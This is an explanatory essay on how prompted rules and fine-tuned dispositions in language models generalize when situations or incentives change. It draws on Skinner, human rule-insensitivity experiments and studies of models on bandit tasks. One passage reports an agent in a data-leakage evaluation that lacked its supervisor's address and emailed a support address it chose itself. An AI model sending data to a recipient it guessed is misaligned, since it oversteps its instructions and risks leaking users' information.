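# Stated rules and trained-in dispositions in AI systems: how each generalizes

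## What a stated rule and a trained-in disposition are

People have two main ways to get a large language model, a program that produces text, to behave as they want. A stated rule is a written instruction that the model receives whenever it acts, usually in its prompt. A trained-in disposition is a tendency, acquired through training, to behave as they want with no instruction present. The two can look identical in ordinary cases, but they may lead to different behavior in situations that nobody tested or when the incentives change. A developer would like to know in advance which will still produce the intended behavior.

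Suppose a shop wants its customer-service model never to refund more than 100 dollars. One version of the model has that rule in its prompt. Another version has no such rule in its prompt, but the shop has trained it on several thousand transcripts of past chats in which the agent never refunds more than 100 dollars. When a customer asks for 130 dollars back on a pair of headphones, both versions decline.

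Suppose the shop has charged a customer twice for an 80-dollar kettle and owes back both payments. This could count as one refund of 160 dollars, two refunds of 80, or the correction of a mistake that the shop never meant the limit to cover. The prompted version can work from the wording of its rule. In a test run that *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) reproduces, an agent (a model that can take actions such as sending email) had a refund policy under which it should email its supervisor, but the policy didn't include the supervisor's address. In its written reasoning, the agent noted the gap, chose an agent support address from the policy, and drafted the email. The fine-tuned version of the shop's model has no text to consult. Its transcripts are consistent with a limit of 100 dollars per payment, a limit per customer, or a habit of turning down anyone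 who asks for a lot, and only a case like the kettle will show which of these it has learned.

Suppose also that refusing starts to cost the shop money, because customers the model turns down go to their bank, which reverses the payment and charges the shop a fee. Whether either version then stops refusing depends on what "incentives" means for such a system.

### Skinner's distinction

The contrast is older than language models. In *Contingencies of Reinforcement*, the behavioural psychologist B. F. Skinner (1969) distinguished contingency-shaped behaviour from rule-governed behaviour. A contingency is the relation between an action and its consequences, such as how often a choice wins points. Consequences directly shape the first kind of behaviour, while the second follows a description of them. Skinner compared a baseball outfielder with the commander of a ship recovering a returning satellite,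 who both try to be underneath a falling object when it comes down. Catching and missing many balls has shaped how the outfielder runs, whereas the commander has no such history and steers by rules.

Skinner held that rule-governed behaviour is "never exactly like" contingency-shaped behaviour, even when the two look almost identical, because different variables control them. A blacksmith works the bellows as he does because of how the strokes affect the coals. His apprentice may work them by reciting a verse that calls for full strokes, quick on the way up and slow on the way down, and may never see the fire. If the coals began to need a different stroke, the smith would probably adjust, while the apprentice would probably keep following the verse.

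A rule probably never fully describes the contingencies behind it, so behaviour that follows the rule will differ in its details from behaviour shaped by the contingencies themselves. Consequences make an action more or less likely, but a rule that describes those consequences affects behaviour only when something else backs it, such as a penalty for disobedience or past benefits from taking advice. Skinner noted briefly that rules can become troublesome when contingencies change and the rules do not. Psychologists later studied this in the laboratory as rule-based insensitivity, in which people who were given a rule keep up the old behaviour for longer after the contingencies change than people who never received the rule.

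Skinner (1984), in *An operant analysis of problem solving*, distinguished four things: the system that sets the contingencies, the behaviour they shape, the rules that people derive from them, and the behaviour that those rules bring about. In the shop, the system consists of the customers, their banks and the accounts. Contingencies shaped a veteran clerk's feel for when to give way. The 100-dollar limit is a rule, and the prompted model's refusals are the behaviour it brings about. The fine-tuned model is harder to place because it copied clerks who may have learned from losing the shop customers, but it did not learn that way itself.

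Verplanck, in *The Egg Revealed*, a reply to Skinner, accepted the distinction but complained that "contingency-shaped" seems to leave out imitation. Skinner's own view was that a model to imitate is a "fragmentary rule", which would put a stack of transcripts closer to an instruction than to experience. So his pair of terms does not map neatly onto prompting and training. Only training by reward resembles what happened to the outfielder. (Skinner thought that computers merely follow rules, which was fair enough in 1969.)

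### Context, weights and training

Given some text, a language model computes the probability of each possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. To write an answer, the software picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats. The model's context is everything it receives before it answers: the system prompt (a company's standing instructions), the conversation so far, and the results of any actions the model has taken. The model's response to a context depends on its weights, which are numbers that training adjusts and that normally stay fixed while the model is in use.

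Training starts with predicting a vast amount of text, much of it from the web. This alone does not produce an assistant. Lambert (2025) gives an example in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the later stages of training. Given the prompt "What is the capital of France?", a model trained only to predict text may continue with the same question about Germany and then Italy. Developers therefore train the model further, which is called fine-tuning. In supervised fine-tuning, they supply example conversations, called demonstrations, and adjust the weights to make the example answers more probable. The objective is still to predict the next token, but usually only the tokens of the answers count. Reinforcement learning needs no example answers. The model writes several answers, a scoring procedure grades them, and the algorithm adjusts the weights to make the tokens of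 the better answers more likely.

Write p(y | x, c; w) for the probability that the model gives answer y when the request is x, the instruction is c and the weights are w. Because the model writes one token at a time, this is a product:

p(y | x, c; w) = ∏ₜ p(yₜ | x, c, y₁ … yₜ₋₁; w)

A stated rule changes only c, whereas training changes w. If w₀ stands for the weights before the shop does anything, the prompted version answers according to p(y | x, c; w₀) and the fine-tuned version according to p(y | x; w₁). Supervised fine-tuning adjusts the weights to reduce −Σ log p(yₜ | …; w) over the answers in the transcripts, while reinforcement learning adjusts them to raise the average score of the model's own answers. Neither objective includes c, and neither constrains the model much on requests that are out-of-distribution, meaning unlike anything in the training data, such as the kettle request.

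Keeping w fixed makes it easier for experimenters to separate the effect of a prompt from the effect of training. For this reason, *A Cracked Mirror* (2026), a study of how people perceive gender performance by language models, uses system instructions rather than fine-tuning.

A change in w can show up where no prompt calls for it. *Modeling Pathology-Like Behavioral Patterns in Language Models Through Behavioral Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes models fine-tuned mainly on choices of action, such as staying in bed, with no explicit training on feelings. The models' language also took on a depressive tone, even without a specific prompt. The paper calls this bias "intrinsic" and the behaviour of models that were only prompted to act the part "simulated". A plainer reading is that fine-tuning had changed w and the prompt had not.

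### Description or examples, prompt or weights

The two versions of the shop's model differ in two ways. The prompted version has a description of the behaviour in its context, while the fine-tuned version has learned the behaviour from examples, through changes to its weights. If they treat the kettle differently, we can't tell whether that is because one got a description and the other got examples, or because one tuned the weights and the other used the context. The refund limit can take four forms, since either a description or examples can go into either the context or the weights.

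| | In the prompt (changes c) | In the weights (changes w) |
|---|---|---|
| **Description** | The system prompt contains the sentence "Never refund more than 100 dollars." | The shop fine-tunes the model on manuals, paraphrases and articles that state the limit and the reasons for it. |
| **Examples** | The shop pastes twenty past chats into the prompt, none with a refund above 100 dollars. | The shop fine-tunes the model on thousands of such chats. |

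Comparing two cells in the same row tests prompt against weights, and comparing two in the same column tests description against examples. Both comparisons require the cells to have matching content, which is hard to arrange. *TOD-ProcBench* (2025), a test of how well models follow complex instructions in customer-service dialogues, has a language model turn groups of conversations into written if-then policies. In a sample conversation used as a guide, a gold-level member asks for a refund by check instead of a gift card and gets it. The accompanying policy also covers customers whose request the agent must refuse, which a conversation where the request was granted could hardly have shown. Descriptions settle cases that examples leave open, but they may omit the tone and order of questions that examples carry.

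In *Analyzing and Internalizing Complex Policy Documents for LLM Agents*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested something close to the refund case at scale. Company policies can take up a large part of an agent's prompt, so they tried to train the policy into the model and then remove it from the prompt, aiming for p(y | x; w₁) ≈ p(y | x, c; w₀). (Context distillation has the same aim and trains a model to answer without an instruction as it would with one.) They compared fine-tuning on up to 30,000 worked transcripts with a recipe that first trained the model on paraphrases of the policy, questions about it and simulated scenarios, then added the transcripts. On policies with deeply nested conditions, Qwen-3-32B completed 53% of tasks with the policy in its prompt. With the policy removed, it completed 36% after training on 30,000 transcripts alone and 47% after the fuller recipe.

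The gap widened when the researchers added new rules that overrode part of the old policy. Prompting again scored 53%, while the model trained on transcripts alone scored zero and the one trained with the fuller recipe scored 25%. When new rules replaced the whole policy, the fuller recipe scored only 5%. These results mainly compare putting a policy in the prompt with training it into the weights. They are weaker evidence about descriptions versus examples, because the fuller recipe combined both and used more training text. They also come from single runs, and prompting did not always do better. The older Qwen-2.5-32B completed 1% of the original tasks with the policy in its prompt and 85% after the fuller training.

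### Three meanings of "changed incentives"

Payoffs can shift while a model is making a series of choices, so that a choice that used to win points begins to lose. The points the model wins appear in its context as it goes. In the shop's case, a notice of the bank's fee would follow each refusal within one long context.

A prompt can also describe the stakes, for instance by including a line that every refusal now costs the shop 40 dollars. The model then receives a description of losses without incurring any. Skinner noticed this substitution in experiments on people. On the B. F. Skinner Foundation's page *Contingencies of Reinforcement. Chapter 5*, he observed that instructions replace a history of reinforcement or punishment with "a promise or threat".

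Developers can also change the reward in later training so that refusals that lose a customer score badly. This acts on the disposition itself by moving the weights from w₁ to w₂. Describing different payoffs or stakes to the model only adds text to the context and leaves the weights unchanged.

This is more than a point of vocabulary because the model's weights are fixed while it is in use. Losing one customer after another changes a human clerk, even if nobody points out the pattern. If the bank's fees pile up in the shop's accounts but never appear in the context, the model's probabilities for a given request stay the same, whether the model was prompted or fine-tuned. During use, consequences can affect a trained-in disposition only through the context, and only as far as earlier training has made the weights responsive to that kind of information. Even a model trained by reward therefore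 differs in one respect from the outfielder, who is still learning during the game.

### Obedience as a trained-in disposition

The main complication is that a model follows its prompt because training has made it do so. The model in Lambert's example, which answers a question with more questions, might well treat the refund limit as the first line of a staff manual and continue the manual. Skinner made a similar point about people, who he thought tend to take advice because taking similar advice has brought rewards before. In p(y | x, c; w), the effect of the instruction always depends on w, including how literally the prompted version takes "100 dollars" and whether it keeps to the limit when a customer is angry. Trained-in behaviour can also depend on the context. The models that Liu and colleagues trained still received a short policy number in the prompt as a cue for recall. Rules and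 dispositions therefore differ in degree and in where the information is stored.

The location is itself partly a matter of bookkeeping, as Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, showed mathematically. Language models are mostly transformers, stacks of blocks in which an attention layer draws in information from the context and passes its output to an ordinary neural network. Let W be the first weight matrix of that network, A(c, x) the attention output with the instruction present, and A(x) the output without it. Removing the instruction and adding the following matrix to W leaves the block's output unchanged:

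ΔWₓ = W [A(c, x) − A(x)] A(x)ᵀ / ‖A(x)‖²

Multiplying W + ΔWₓ by A(x) confirms this, because the result is W A(c, x), which is what the network would have received with the instruction in place. In a ten-layer transformer that the researchers trained on linear regression, the two computations agreed to within about 10⁻⁶. *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (Innocenti and Achour, 2025) extended an earlier form of the result to every position in the text, to later blocks and to blocks with the usual normalisation step.

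The formula gives the weight change that would have had the same effect as the prompt, though no weights change when a model reads one. The subscript x shows that this equivalent change differs from one request to the next, which suggests that in general no single fixed change to the weights can reproduce an instruction exactly. Dherin and colleagues also used least squares to fit one fixed change to many requests at once. In a one-layer model on regression tasks, fitting it to more requests made it work better on new ones, up to the 100 they tried. Those tasks are much simpler than following a refund policy, but the work does make the contrast fairly exact. A stated rule works like a new adjustment for each request, while training has to find one adjustment that works for all of them.

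## Rule-following and changed consequences in human experiments

The idea that stated rules and learned dispositions respond differently to new incentives comes largely from experiments in which people pressed buttons for points. The experimenter told some participants how to earn points and left others to find out by trial and error. Partway through, the experimenter changed how points were earned, usually without warning, and compared how well the two groups adapted.

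These experiments compare learning a rule from a description with learning it from experience. They don't directly test the difference between putting a rule in a model's prompt and training it into the weights, because a person who reads a rule and a person who works it out both store it in the same brain, and both keep learning throughout the session.

### The matching task

A good example is the matching-to-sample task that Kissi, Harte and colleagues (2020) describe in *The rule-based insensitivity effect*, a systematic review of this research. On every trial, a computer shows a sample such as TTT at the top of the screen and three figures below it. One shares two symbols with the sample (TT%), one shares one (T%%) and one shares none (%%%). In the first phase, participants earn points by choosing the figure most like the sample. One group learns this from the instructions, while the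 other has to discover it.

In the second phase, participants earn points only for choosing the figure least like the sample. A participant who sees TTT and picks TT%, as the instructions said, now earns nothing, while picking %%% earns a point. If the instructed group keeps choosing the old figure more than the uninstructed group does, the experiment has found rule-based insensitivity. The uninstructed group is needed because anyone who has made the same choice dozens of times may take a while to drop it, even without instructions.

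The instruction is true when participants read it, and nobody withdraws it when it becomes false. Participants who keep following it may have sensible reasons. They may think a run of lost points is bad luck, or assume that the experimenter still wants them to follow the instruction.

### Pressing keys for cents

Earlier experiments used simpler actions and subtler changes. By the late 1960s, psychologists had noticed that people often failed to adjust to a schedule of rewards the way rats and pigeons do. *Instructional Influence on Human Performance* (Shimoff and Matthews, 1980), a report for the US Army, cites a 1969 study by Weiner in which every fortieth press at first earned a reward. Later, the reward went to the first press after a fixed time, so nearly all the other presses were wasted, but people kept pressing at the same rate.

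One possible reason was that experimenters usually tell people what to do but have to shape an animal's behaviour by rewarding closer and closer approximations to the action they want. Matthews, Shimoff and two colleagues tested this in 1977 with pairs of people. One partner earned points after a varying number of presses. Each time that partner scored, the other partner's next press scored too. Both therefore earned points at nearly the same rate, but only the first could earn more by pressing faster. When the experimenters had shaped the pressing, the first partners pressed considerably faster than the second. When they had shown people how to press, there was no systematic difference.

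The "instruction" in that experiment was a silent demonstration. This fits Skinner's view that a model to imitate is a fragmentary rule, but it also means that this line of research often groups descriptions and demonstrations together, so it is a poor guide to whether a language model would learn something different from a written policy than from sample conversations.

Galizio (1979) suggested that instructed people fail to adjust because instructions often lead them to press fast and steadily, and someone who never slows down can't find out that slowing down would be better. In Galizio's experiment, as Shimoff and Matthews report it, people pressed to postpone a loss of points, and did so at roughly the same rate whether the postponement was 10 seconds or 60.

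To test the explanation, Shimoff and Matthews needed people who would press slowly when instructed to. They put students in a soundproofed cubicle with a telegraph key. Pressing the key occasionally lit some red lamps, and the student could then press a button to collect a point worth one cent. A notice on the wall told everyone to earn as many points as they could. For the instructed students, it added: "You must press slowly; pressing too rapidly will not work." The experimenter also showed them a few slow presses. The other students got no such advice, and the experimenter shaped their pressing instead.

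At first the advice was accurate, because a press counted only if it followed a pause of three or four seconds. Later the researchers removed or shortened the required pause without signaling the change. In their first experiment, the change made little difference to earnings, since a point became available only about every 15 seconds however fast a student pressed. In their second, each press that followed a long enough pause had a one-in-four chance of earning a point, and the required pause fell from four seconds to one. A perfectly paced student could earn about 3.75 cents a minute before the change and 15 cents after it, so anyone who kept to the old pace missed three quarters of the possible earnings.

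| Change | Shaped students who sped up | Instructed students who sped up |
|---|---|---|
| Pause no longer required; faster pressing earns almost nothing extra | 6 of 11 | 4 of 10 |
| Required pause cut from 4 seconds to 1; faster pressing earns up to four times as much | 4 of 6, all within about ten minutes | 3 of 8, all more slowly |

In *Uninstructed Human Responding*, a journal article on experiments which used the same design, Shimoff, Catania and Matthews (1981) report that shaped pressing usually sped up and instructed pressing usually stayed slow. The counts are less striking. Across both experiments, 10 of 17 shaped students sped up, compared with 7 of 18 instructed ones, a gap that chance could easily produce. The difference in how soon they sped up is more persuasive. Some of the shaped students who didn't adjust had little opportunity to, because three pressed so rarely that the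 change hardly affected them and another seemed to be asleep for part of some sessions.

The experiments are evidence that Galizio's explanation is incomplete. Most of the instructed students who stayed slow did so even after encountering the new conditions. Shimoff and Matthews still thought such encounters mattered in the long run, because several instructed students eventually sped up. They expected insensitivity to last longest when an instruction keeps people from ever encountering the new consequences.

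*Instructions, Multiple Schedules, and Extinction* (Hayes, Brownstein and colleagues, 1986) compared two common tests of rule-following. In one, two reward schedules alternate. In the other, a single schedule changes after the person's behaviour has settled. Someone told to "press fast for the left light and slowly for the right one" can pass the first test just by obeying. Only a change that the instruction doesn't cover can show whether the person is responding to the rule or to the points.

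### Why people keep to a rule

Another explanation is social. *Development and initial validation of the Generalized Tracking Questionnaire* (Ruiz, García-Martín and colleagues, 2020) describes two reasons for following a rule, first distinguished by Zettle and Hayes. Pliance is following a rule because other people have rewarded you for doing as you were told. Tracking is following a rule because following such rules has tended to work. A child who takes an umbrella to please a parent shows pliance, and one who takes it because forecasts have usually been right shows tracking. After a month of wrong forecasts, the second child will probably leave the umbrella at home, but the first may carry it for as long as the parent approves.

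On this account, people in an experiment keep pressing slowly because the experimenter told them to, even when it loses them points. If so, their insensitivity to the changed consequences should weaken when nobody is watching, and Kissi and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that it does. It doesn't disappear, though, since their tables list three studies that found the effect with the experimenter out of the room.

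Ruiz and colleagues acknowledge that pliance and tracking are hard to separate in the laboratory, because the difference depends on a person's history, not on the rule's wording. The instruction "Press slowly" could produce either. Researchers have therefore turned to questionnaires that treat the two as traits, with items such as "I make decisions based on my experience and not on what others say" for tracking. Scores on a pliance questionnaire correlate with performance on card-sorting and gambling tasks in which people have to adjust to changing payoffs. But the questionnaires rely on self-report, and a correlation can't establish that pliance caused the failure to adapt.

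Lyons and Zettle (2025), in *The Role of Dispositional Rule-Following and Metaphors About Psychological Flexibility*, combined the questionnaires with an experiment. They gave 105 students a button that took away a point about every ten clicks but added five points for a click made at least 15 seconds after the last one. Beforehand, some students read a story about a houseplant that suffers from too much watering, which hinted that doing less might work better. The others read a passage with no useful hint. The story made no overall difference. Students who scored high on tracking and read the story were the most likely to slow down and start gaining points, while those who read it and scored low on both tracking and pliance were the least likely. That fits the theory, though only about two thirds of those who read the story identified its intended message afterwards.

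When developers train a language model by grading whether its answers comply with an instruction, the model's history resembles pliance more than tracking, because the grade depends on compliance rather than the outcome. A history closer to tracking would require tasks in which following an instruction sometimes fails and the score depends on the outcome.

People may also keep to a rule because it has been right so far. In the matching task, following the instruction earns points for many trials before it fails, so participants have good reason to trust it. Kissi and colleagues cite earlier findings that people are less prone to insensitivity when the instructions they received before the change were inaccurate, and also when responding to the real contingencies earns more than following the rule.

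Ruiz Méndez (2024), in *Toward a Procedure to Study Rule-Governed Choice*, looked more directly at how rewards affect a rule's influence. Eight students each learned two rules of the form "when the circle is red, press the left chest" and "when the circle is blue, press the right chest". Following one rule earned a point about every 10 seconds, and following the other earned one about every 60 seconds. The students obeyed both rules almost perfectly when the circles appeared separately. When both circles appeared at once and the rules conflicted, the students favoured the rule that had earned more points.

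This suggests that people's obedience depends on results even when it looks unconditional. The evidence isn't conclusive, because participants in a second experiment, who were given the circles and the points but no rules, also favoured the side that went with the circle that earned more points. The students in the first experiment may simply have preferred a colour.

### Instructions that direct attention to results

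If instructions can make people insensitive to changed consequences, the content of the instruction should matter. Shimoff and Matthews suggested that Skinner's blacksmith could give his apprentice the usual advice about the bellows and also tell him to make sure the fire was still burning. They then tried something similar with three students, who were given a notice saying that their task was to solve the problem of how to earn the most points. The required pause alternated between four seconds and one second every 12 minutes.

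One student made 126 presses in the first period, then 293, 197 and 338, speeding up whenever the shorter pause was enough. Another showed the same alternation, with 174, 225, 128 and 255. The third sped up at first but did not slow down again. The evidence is weak, since there were only three students and no comparison group of their own, but it suggests that insensitivity comes less from instruction itself than from instructions that fix the action and leave out its purpose. The shop's limit of 100 dollars is an instruction of that sort. "Keep refunds low without driving customers to their banks" would leave a prompted model more room to respond to the bank's fees, if it could see them.

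Shimoff and Matthews pointed out that instructions are often useful because they make people less responsive to immediate consequences. Drivers can't learn every safety rule from accidents, and an army wants soldiers to observe protocol even when nothing in the situation rewards it. The shop probably wants its model to keep to the limit when a customer shouts, and might want it to drop the limit if it is losing money. Keeping to the limit would be insensitive to consequences in both cases, but it would be a failure only when the limit is losing money.

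### How strong the evidence is

The review by Kissi and colleagues is the best guide to how often the effect occurs. They searched four databases in 2017 and assessed 1,464 records. They kept experiments on adults, with at least ten people in each group, in which a rule was accurate at first and later became inaccurate. This left 21 studies, of which 20 were relevant to whether the effect exists in adults generally. Only 11 of the 20 had an uninstructed group for comparison, and in all 11 the instructed participants kept to the old behaviour more.

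Six studies, with 377 participants in total, reported enough detail for the reviewers to estimate the size of the effect. They estimated a standardised difference, which is the gap between the group averages divided by the typical spread within a group, of 0.76 (95% confidence interval 0.41 to 1.12). If scores follow a bell curve, the average instructed person adapted less well than about 78% of uninstructed people. The effect is substantial, but many instructed people would still adapt better than the average uninstructed person.

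The estimate may be too high. Kissi and colleagues found it suspicious that every study reported an effect in the same direction, since journals tend to publish positive results. Their criterion for rule-following was also lenient. Behaviour counted as following the old rule if it did so on at least a few trials, but as following the new contingency only if it did so on every trial. However, the agreement between studies is less suspicious than it looks. If the true effect were anywhere near 0.76, nearly all studies of about 60 people, roughly the average here, would find an effect in the same direction even without publication bias.

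The requirement of ten people per group excluded 41 papers and probably explains why the 1981 study by Shimoff and colleagues is not among the 21. So the review is largely independent of the small experiments that made the effect well known. It provides no evidence for the popular clinical idea that this insensitivity is worse in people with depression or other psychological problems, because only one eligible study had addressed this, and it had no uninstructed group.

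### The rules people make up for themselves

The reviewers' main criticism is that none of the 11 studies checked what the uninstructed participants were thinking. Adults rarely learn by trial and error without putting what they learn into words. After a few trials of the matching task, someone with no instructions may well think "pick the most similar one" and then follow the same rule the experimenter gave the other group. Both groups would then be following rules, so comparing them couldn't show how following a rule differs from learning by experience.

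Shimoff and Matthews encountered this problem in their fourth experiment in 1980. Two buttons alternated every minute. Rewards depended on the number of presses for one button and on how much time had passed for the other, so it made sense to press the first one faster. Three instructed students never distinguished between the buttons, but only three of seven students whose pressing the experimenters had shaped showed any sign of doing so, one of them immediately. The researchers suspected that the others had silently told themselves something like "keep pressing" for both buttons.

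In a fifth experiment, they had seven students stop every ten minutes and write down what they thought earned points on each button. Accurate guesses usually came before appropriate pressing, as one would expect if people act on their own rules. But students often kept pressing in the old way after writing down the right answer. One described both buttons correctly in the second session but did not press accordingly until the third. Another wrote about irrelevant things, such as the position of the headphones, and never pressed the two buttons differently.

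These results suggest that much supposedly uninstructed behaviour is partly rule-governed, and also that a person can state the correct rule without acting on it. Consistent with this, Ruiz and colleagues report that children who can't yet talk respond to reward schedules much as animals do, while people who can talk respond differently, as one would expect if talking to oneself interferes.

The criticism casts more doubt on the explanation of the effect than on the effect itself. If researchers assign people to the groups at random and give only one group an instruction, a reliable difference afterwards is due to the instruction, whatever the other group was thinking. (Most of the 21 studies did not report enough about assignment and similar matters for the reviewers to rule out other sources of bias.) The groups may differ because one followed a rule and the other responded directly to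 points. But they may also differ because people defer to an experimenter's rule and feel free to revise their own, in which case the evidence concerns authority at least as much as rules.

An experiment could separate these possibilities by having uninstructed participants write down their guesses, then comparing people who held the same rule but got it from different sources. However, writing down a guess might lead someone to start following it. Another experiment could give everyone the same sentence and vary only whether it came from the experimenter or from another participant's unverified guess.

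### When experience fails to change behaviour

Behaviour that people have learned from consequences can also continue after the consequences change. The clearest case is a habit, in the technical sense of a learned action that persists when its outcome has lost its value. To test for a habit, a researcher might train a rat to press a lever for food, let it eat until it no longer wants any, and then return it to the lever. A rat that presses as much as before is acting from habit. This procedure, called outcome devaluation, changes how much the animal wants the outcome, whereas the experiments on rules change which action produces it.

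A related failure occurs when an action that used to bring only rewards starts to bring losses as well. In *Punishment insensitivity in humans is due to failures in instrumental contingency learning*, Jean-Richard-dit-Bressel, Lee and colleagues (2021) had 135 people play a game in which they clicked on two planets. For the first six minutes, a click on either planet had an even chance of earning 100 points. After that, each click on one planet also had a one-in-five chance of summoning a pirate ship, which took a fifth of the player's points unless the player blocked it with a shield. Clicks on the other planet could summon only a harmless ship.

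After three rounds with the pirates, 43 players strongly preferred the safe planet. The other 92 showed no reliable preference and, on average, made no significant gain in points over those rounds. They disliked losing points as much as the successful players did, and they knew which ship was dangerous. But they had not learned that their own clicks on a particular planet brought it, and the researchers attribute their persistence to this. Habit is an unlikely explanation after six minutes of practice. The experiment is also not a devaluation test, because clicks on the dangerous planet still earned points.

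Other experiments without detailed instructions show similar failures. Lyons and Zettle cite an estimate that 47% of people who get only vague instructions do not adapt their responses to the reward schedule. So people who learn from consequences can still fail to respond to new ones, particularly when the new consequence is delayed, rare, or also follows other actions. The shop's bank fees have all three features, so a clerk with years of experience might never connect them with particular refusals. In that case, a colleague who read a notice about the fees would probably change their behavior sooner.

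## How language models treat a stated rule when following it stops paying

Experiments on people still find rule-based insensitivity, as Martínez-Carrillo and Ruiz did in *Rule-based insensitivity to contingencies according to self-reported generalized pliance/tracking* (2026). Language models allow a cleaner comparison in one respect, because an experimenter can run the same model with and without a sentence in its prompt, knowing that nothing else about the model differs.

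The results so far seem to conflict. Models given a tip about how to win often keep following it after it stops being true, while agents given a rule often break it when it interferes with their task.

### A tip that stops being true

In *Prompt carefully! ChatGPT displays rule-based insensitivity to contingencies*, Ruiz and Cardona-Betancourt (2026) adapted the human experiments for four models. On each trial, a model chose whether to play rock-paper-scissors against Sam or Alex. For the first 40 trials, playing one of them, say Sam, gave the model a 70% chance of winning, 15% of tying and 15% of losing. The researchers then reversed the odds for another 40 trials, which made Alex the better choice.

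The prompt described the first block's easier opponent in only half of the conditions, with a sentence such as "Sam is not very good at this game." The researchers also ran each version with and without extended reasoning, a setting in which the model writes out its reasoning before it answers.

All four models showed rule-based insensitivity, but to very different degrees. GPT 5.2 and Grok 4.1 Fast hardly adjusted when they had the tip. Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Opus 4.5 responded more to the reversal, and the journal's summary of the study calls Claude "flexible". Extended reasoning affected the models differently and did little overall to reduce the insensitivity. These were leading models in January 2026, and their developers have since released stronger ones.

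The tip about Sam is a rule in Skinner's sense because it describes contingencies, but it isn't a command. It also stays in the context, so the model processes it again before every choice, alongside a growing list of results that contradict it, whereas a person in the matching task reads the instructions once. The model's weights are the same with or without the tip, and the results appear in the context either way, so the study compares a description plus experience with experience alone, not a prompt with training.

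### How much persistence the tip could justify

A player with good grounds to think Sam is weak shouldn't abandon Sam after one loss. To work out how much persistence is reasonable, suppose the worse choice had mirror-image odds, with a 15% chance of a win, 15% of a tie and 70% of a loss.

A loss to Sam is then 70/15, or about 4.7, times as likely if Sam has become the stronger opponent as it is if Sam is still the weaker one. A win is 4.7 times less likely, and a tie is equally likely either way. Taking natural logarithms makes it possible to add up the evidence, in units called nats. Each loss counts 1.54 nats towards a reversal and each win counts 1.54 nats against one. After the odds have changed, a player who keeps choosing Sam therefore gains, on average,

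0.70 × 1.54 − 0.15 × 1.54 ≈ 0.85 nats per trial.

A player who initially trusts the tip at odds of 99 to 1 starts with log odds of ln 99, or about 4.6 nats, in Sam's favour. Three more losses than wins cancel this, which takes five or six trials on average. So the tip itself justifies about five or six extra trials with Sam.

However, the player has also seen 40 trials in which Sam was weak. At 0.85 nats each, those trials provide about 34 nats of evidence, or odds of roughly 500 trillion to one. Even without the tip, a learner that assumes the opponents never change would need about 40 more trials to undo that evidence, so it would favour Sam for nearly the whole second block. With the tip, it would need about 45 trials and would favour Sam to the end.

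By contrast, a learner that expects occasional changes might put the chance of a reversal at one in 50 on every trial. Its confidence about the next trial could then never exceed 49 to 1, or 3.9 nats, however often Sam had lost. It would switch to Alex after about five trials, and by then the tip would hardly matter. The tip could still delay the switch by suggesting that Sam's weakness is permanent. If the tip lowered the expected chance of a reversal to one in 10,000, the learner would switch after about eleven trials.

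The condition without the tip is therefore essential, like the uninstructed group in the human experiments, because only the difference between the two conditions measures the effect of the tip. On the assumptions above, the tip justifies about six more choices of Sam out of 40, so a gap much larger than 15 percentage points would be hard to defend as reasonable caution. (A model that has to estimate the odds, which this ideal learner knows, could sensibly take longer to switch, but that applies with or without the tip.)

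### Persistence without a rule

Models can be very persistent when nobody has given them a rule. In *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads*, Wang, Ward and Zhang (2026) tested DeepSeek, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 on two-armed bandits, which are repeated choices between two options with unknown odds. The prompt described a space explorer who looks for gold on Planet X or Planet Y and listed the result of every earlier trip. Each model played 200 games of 100 trials in each condition.

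When both planets had a 25% chance of reward, people split their choices about evenly. The models nearly always started with X and then tended to settle on one planet. At the least random setting, in at least 90% of its games, each model chose the same planet at least 80% of the time. After a trip that found nothing, DeepSeek and Gemini switched planets 3% of the time and GPT-4.1 did so 9% of the time.

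This looks worse than it is. When the two planets pay equally, staying put costs nothing, and when one planet paid 75% of the time, the models usually found it and were right to stay after an occasional failure. But they rarely checked the other planet in either case. Wang and colleagues fitted a standard learning model, in which the estimated value V of a planet moves after each reward r by a fraction A of the error:

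V ← V + A(r − V)

Across the models and settings, the typical value of A was between 0.09 and 0.22 when the planets were equally rewarding, and between 0.17 and 0.33 when they weren't. A learner that updates this slowly and nearly always picks the option with the higher estimate would be slow to react if the odds reversed. This is a prediction, because Wang and colleagues never reversed the odds. The models could also answer with only one token, so they couldn't reason in writing.

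An older benchmark, *Reflection-Bench* (2024), did include reversals. In one of its bandit tasks, the rewarding arm switched in a regular two-step pattern. None of the models detected the pattern, and they kept making the same mistakes through all 20 blocks.

Part of the persistence may be plain copying, since language models tend to repeat text that is already in their context. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) measured this in six small models working as agents. When the transcript included a failed action and its error message, all six became more likely to write exactly the same action again. When the software always picked the most probable next token, the models reproduced the failed action word for word in 19% of cases, compared with none before the failure. Most of the effect came from the presence of the text, and the content of the error message made little difference. In the rock-paper-scissors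 task, a model that has chosen Sam 40 times has those choices in its context, which may make it more likely to choose Sam again.

Copying would raise persistence in both conditions, but not necessarily by the same amount. A tip makes a model choose Sam more consistently in the first block, which leaves more choices of Sam in the context for it to copy later. The tip could therefore increase persistence after the reversal even if the tip itself no longer influenced the model's choices. Researchers could test this by showing the model the same record of the first 40 trials with and without the tip and comparing the choices that follow.

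### Words that mislead and words that help

Even a one-word label can act as a tip. In *Semantic Bandits*, Austin, Suleman and Cheung (2026) gave models three options with average rewards of 75, 50 and 25 points. In one condition, the best option was labeled "Lowest" and the worst was labeled "Highest". In a control condition, the labels were random strings such as "f4tjo5". The researchers measured regret on a scale from 0 (always choosing the best option) to 1 (always choosing the worst).

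In a version of the task about choosing farmland, the misleading labels raised Qwen3-32B's regret from 0.15 to 0.71 and OLMo-3.1-32B's from 0.47 to 0.91. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite's regret barely changed, going from 0.15 to 0.17, but in a clothing task, labels that drew on knowledge of the world raised it from 0.15 to 0.56.

The models had little chance to discover that the label was wrong. The option labeled "Highest" earned 25 points, and a model that hadn't tried the others had no reason to think they would earn more. Galizio explains instructed people's failure to adjust in the same way. When all the rewards were negative, the models explored much more and the labels lost most of their influence, perhaps because a loss prompts a model to try something else whatever the alternatives are. In the rock-paper-scissors task, losses do follow the reversal, so a lack of exploration explains less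 of the models' behavior there.

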